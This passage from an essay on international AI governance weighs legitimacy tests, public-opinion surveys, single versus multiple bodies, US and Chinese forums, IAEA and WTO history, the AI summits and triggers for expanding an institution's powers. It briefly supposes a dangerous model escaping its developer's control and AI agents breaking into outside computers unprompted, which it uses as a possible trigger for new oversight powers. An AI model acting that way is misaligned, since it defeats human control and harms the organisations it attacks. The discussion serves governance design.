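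They propose three tests instead:

- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution does not persistently violate basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it provides something that states could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct matches its own procedures and goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq did badly here, because more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

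An institution can fail one of these tests and still deserve support if the alternatives are bad enough. Outsiders also need enough information to apply the tests. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to justify controversial policies in public and to let outsiders challenge the institutions' terms of accountability. They point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.

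The comparative benefit test favours institutions that start early. If ten governments test AI models together and no wider body can do the job, excluding other countries counts less against them, though this defence weakens once a more inclusive body becomes feasible. Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", or assigning a duty to an institution just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. So a small testing body would not be illegitimate merely because it did nothing to spread AI to poorer countries.

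Building fast therefore damages legitimacy most when the founders leave outsiders no way to challenge their rules later. A club could avoid this with fairly little effort by publishing draft standards, inviting comments from non-members and answering them. It would have to keep some test results secret, since a description of how a model helped someone make a weapon would itself be dangerous. Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can have drawbacks, but they would make the institution justify each exception.

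### Do people care more about procedures or results?

In autumn 2016, political scientists tested this question with 5,721 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most participants read short favourable descriptions of the UN or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example that the IMF responds on time to financial crises. A control group read none. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

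| What the description praised | Procedure or result? | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Support for democracy within countries | Result | 0.53 |
| Efficient decisions | Procedure | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.43 |
| Equal sharing of benefits | Result | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | Result | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.26 |

All six effects were statistically significant when the researchers combined the topics, so both procedures and results matter. None was significant for the UN's work on climate change alone. Equal say, the main advantage of a universal body over a club, had the smallest effect, and the effect of efficiency was almost twice as large. But nobody in the experiment had to judge a body that excluded their own country, because almost every country belongs to the UN and the IMF, so the findings may favour clubs less than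 they appear to.

More power may also reduce public support. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, found that people in Germany and the United States had less confidence in international bodies with extensive authority over their members. A body that starts weak could lose some of its support as it gains powers.

The best evidence on AI comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary policies for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. People chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They favored government over company control, and international over national rules, by only about 3 points each.

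The average masks differences between countries. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. The Chinese and American governments, whose countries have the most important AI developers, would therefore face little public pressure to join an international body. The experiment did not test whether people prefer a small club to a universal organisation, or an imperfect body now to a better one in five years.

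### One central body or many?

In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to ask whether AI governance should have a single central institution. They argued that a central body could have more political weight and would save governments the cost of attending many overlapping meetings, which is hardest on poor countries. They also warned that it might be slow to set up and hard to reform, and that it would have to choose between strict rules that many states would refuse and weak rules that most would accept.

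Cihon and his coauthors concluded that the value of a central body would depend on its design. A good one covering a coherent set of problems could be an improvement, but a bad one, once locked in, might be worse than none. They expected fragmentation to continue and wanted researchers to monitor whether the separate bodies began to coordinate.

Guey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Johannes Geith and others that covered more than a hundred institutions. Many were in Europe, none had authority over the others, and they divided the work only weakly among themselves. When several bodies do similar work, a government can choose the least demanding one. The Carnegie Endowment calls this forum shopping and warns that dissatisfied countries may also set up rival bodies to undermine existing ones. It still expects there to be many institutions, because no single group of members suits every task.

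Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, is more optimistic. His team analysed 1,041 policy documents from bodies as different as NATO, the African Union and the G20, and found similar priorities, including accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers. The bodies' methods differ. On transparency, for example, Asia-Pacific governments in APEC rely on officials to approve decisions made with AI, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants citizens told when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov thinks both approaches let people examine and contest such decisions, so governments could recognise each other's rules without making them identical, and other institutions could carry on if politics blocked one.

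But these documents show what organisations say they want, not what they do. A citizen who learns that an AI system rejected her loan application still can't appeal unless someone has the power to overturn the decision. Many of Turbov's examples also concern the use of AI within one country, and countries can have different rules for that, but a dangerous model that escapes its developer's control would not stay in the country with the weakest rules.

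Chesterman raises the more basic difficulty that proposals for AI governance often explain what "we" should build, while the states and companies with the power to build it have different interests. He recalls that when governments discussed institutions at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, they did not want an ambitious design and had no money for one.

The choice between one body and many is therefore mostly theoretical for now, though some tasks suit a single body better than others. Several institutes can usefully test the same model, because they may notice different flaws. Recording serious incidents in separate regional registers is much less useful than keeping a single one, because investigators may miss a pattern spread across several databases. A limit on training would need common rules for every frontier developer, or companies would move to the most lenient country.

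### Would American and Chinese bodies divide the world?

The United States and China might each lead a separate group of countries. Sam Altman's proposed forum and China's WAICO would be the obvious institutions for this, but neither was operating by November 2026. Guey and colleagues describe WAICO as an example of competitive regime creation, in which states that dislike the rules of existing institutions build new ones.

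The case for an American body is that its members would host most of the leading companies and many of the best testers, so they could examine and restrict models, which WAICO's members mostly can't do. Countries with similar legal systems might also agree sooner on what a developer must disclose, and a group of democracies could refuse to endorse AI systems built for censorship or mass surveillance.

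One argument for a Chinese body is that it could include the countries that such a group would leave out. WAICO does not ask its members to share political values, and it promises help with development. Görgen, the Brazilian government adviser, complains that Washington builds its AI governance "with no treaty, no charter, and no vote". He fears that poorer countries will supply data, energy, minerals and customers while the gains go to whoever owns the computing infrastructure. An institution that offers poorer countries a vote and access to technology has an obvious appeal to them.

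By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, each body would have a different weakness. WAICO's authority comes from the consent of states, some of which don't represent their citizens, although Brazil, South Africa and other democracies have signed. The American forum would have the consent of democracies, but it might answer mainly to the government that controls access to the models, much as the World Bank answered to its donors.

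Having two bodies could do harm if a developer that failed one body's tests could sell to the other's members. But competition might also improve both, by giving Washington a reason to offer poorer countries more access and Beijing a reason to show that its models were safe.

The memberships can overlap. South Africa signed the WAICO agreement and also supported the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models. Turbov describes how ASEAN works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives without adopting any of them. Countries in this position could press both sides to use the same testing methods, so that each body could interpret the other's results.

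### How the IAEA's inspections grew

A government that dislikes a weak club or a thin universal agreement may still support it in the hope of strengthening it later. The IAEA is the most encouraging precedent. Its 1957 statute let it inspect nuclear projects that it helped supply or that the countries involved asked it to check. Suppliers such as the United States wanted assurance that the reactors they exported would not be used to make bombs. Even so, the agency's first inspection rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors.

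The Soviet Union had opposed these inspections but began to support them in 1963. By 1968 the rules also covered large reactors and the plants that make or reprocess fuel. The much bigger change came from a bargain between the superpowers, neither of which wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Moscow was especially worried about West Germany, and China's first nuclear test, in 1964, made the problem more urgent.

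The result was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material in peaceful use, but did not require countries with nuclear weapons to accept any. Governments had agreed on a model for these inspections by spring 1971, fourteen years after the agency's founding.

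The new inspections focused on material that governments had declared. Iraq exploited this by hiding its enrichment work, some of it near buildings that inspectors visited. After the 1991 war exposed the programme, the IAEA's board confirmed in February 1992 that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites. North Korea refused such a request a year later.

In May 1997, six years after the Iraqi discovery and almost forty after the agency's founding, the board approved a model Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report on more of their nuclear activity, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can take environmental samples and can sometimes enter a building on two hours' notice. Each country has to agree to a protocol separately, and more than 140 have brought one into force. Iran signed one in 2003, followed it voluntarily for about two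 years and then stopped.

Six years is fast for a reform at the IAEA but slow compared with progress in AI. If even the slower growth rate used earlier held for that long, the tasks that AI systems can complete would become more than 700 times longer. An AI inspectorate would also be seeking power over the United States and China, whereas the NPT imposed inspections on all but the strongest states.

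### From the GATT to the WTO

The trade system took even longer to strengthen. The GATT took effect provisionally in January 1948. Its members lowered tariffs in successive rounds of talks, and panels of experts came to judge disputes. But every member had to agree before a panel's ruling became official, so the losing government could block it.

The legal scholar Robert Hudec studied trade disputes under GATT up to 1989 and found that about nine in ten valid complaints ended with the complaining government at least partly satisfied. Governments complied partly because they expected to bring their own complaints later. The figure probably overstates how well the system worked, because some governments may not have bothered to complain about a powerful country that they expected to ignore the ruling.

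Pressure for change grew in the 1980s. The United States wanted rules on services and intellectual property and was frustrated by blocked rulings. It increasingly punished countries under its own trade law, and its partners wanted it to stop. Talks on an agreement to satisfy both sides began in September 1986. In 1989 governments gave a country with a complaint the right to a panel to hear it. In April 1994 they signed the agreement to create the WTO, which opened the following January.

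Under the GATT, adopting a ruling required consensus. Governments reversed this for the WTO, whose rulings took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. They also added a court of appeal. Binding rulings came 47 years after the GATT and eight years after the final round of talks began.

The new powers created a legitimacy problem. Members had to accept the agreements as one package, and the United States and the European Community planned to leave the old GATT, so a country that refused would have lost its trading rights with them. The political scientist Richard Steinberg argues that many poorer countries had little real choice. The institution's greater strength also made it a bigger target, and in December 2019 its court of appeal stopped hearing new cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges.

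Historians write more about weak institutions that grew stronger, such as the GATT and the IAEA, than about those that stayed weak. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, secretly expanded its programme. Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in July 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors.

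### The AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits show that an informal process can start quickly and then change purpose. Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023, and it took place less than five months later.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, at ministerial level | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
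| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, but not the US or the UK | Investment, public benefit and sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Development and wider access |

As the summits became more inclusive, they paid less attention to extreme risks, which is what the trade-off between clubs and universal bodies would predict. But other causes contributed. Each host chose its own priorities, and Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden three weeks before the Paris meeting. Chesterman writes that many attendees described the Paris meeting as more a trade show to promote AI than a forum for managing it. The change of subject may well have been an improvement for countries with little AI of their own.

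Progress on some safety commitments slowed after the Seoul summit. Ministers there agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris statement set none. Sixteen companies also promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Several did, but others missed the deadline, and the summits had no secretariat to follow up with them.

The projects that survived the summits' change of focus had their own staff and money. They include the International AI Safety Report and AISI, both announced at Bletchley. Even if a summit is a poor substitute for an institution, it can therefore be a good way to launch one.

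### Designing a body that can grow

Founders can't guarantee that a weak body will become stronger, but they can reduce the number of later decisions needed to strengthen it. The WTO's reversed default is useful because enforcement goes ahead if members do nothing. By contrast, the test-ban treaty stays out of force as long as any one of several named governments does nothing.

Review dates can force governments to reconsider outdated rules. NPT members meet to review the treaty every five years, which would be too slow for AI tests. An AI body could review its technical standards every few months and its powers every year or two. A review can easily turn into a series of speeches if there is no proposal to discuss, so it would help to have someone outside the negotiations, such as the UN panel, report beforehand on what the body had missed.

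Stable funding matters because governments can weaken a body by limiting its budget, without voting against it. They kept the IAEA's regular budget roughly flat in real terms from the mid-1980s until 2003, although the discoveries in Iraq had given its inspectors much more to do. Basing members' contributions on their computing capacity would make an AI body's income grow with its work, but the body would then depend heavily on the United States, which might threaten to withhold its share. Taking money from developers would increase the risk of industry capturing the body.

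Governments can also agree in advance on powers that take effect only after a specified event. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a "snapback" clause. If one participant complained, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China opposed this but could not veto it, and they refused to recognise the result.

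A similar clause for AI might make voluntary incident reporting mandatory, or give outside testers access to models that a company uses only internally. The trigger would be hard to choose. A test score is risky because models can become too capable for the test to measure, as METR found with its longest tasks. A confirmed event is harder to dispute. Governments could agree, for example, that the new powers begin if AI agents break into an outside organisation's computers without being told to. They would also need to name who confirms the break-in, and the developer should not be among them.

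Expiry clauses make it easier for reluctant governments to join, because a mistake will not last for ever. They can also give other members bargaining power. The NPT required a decision after 25 years on whether to extend it. In 1995 countries without nuclear weapons agreed to make it permanent, and in return obtained a stronger review process and a promise to complete the test-ban treaty.

But an expiry date can also make it easier to shut down a body for doing its job. In 2015 the Security Council created a team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria, and its mandate needed regular renewal. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. Russia vetoed the renewal, and the mandate ended three weeks after the report. An AI body that might have to criticise a powerful member would be safer if its mandate continued unless a large majority voted to end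 it.

A weak institution can also become an excuse to do no more. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found evidence of this in experiments on climate policy published in 2019. People were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a painless measure, automatically enrolling households in green energy. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the painless measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

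Ministers may behave differently from people in an experiment, but the remedy is easy enough to try. An AI body could regularly publish a list of the models it had asked to test, the requests that companies or governments had refused, and the incidents it had learned about only from the press. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. If the refusals were public, governments could not easily cite the body's existence as proof that someone was already checking.
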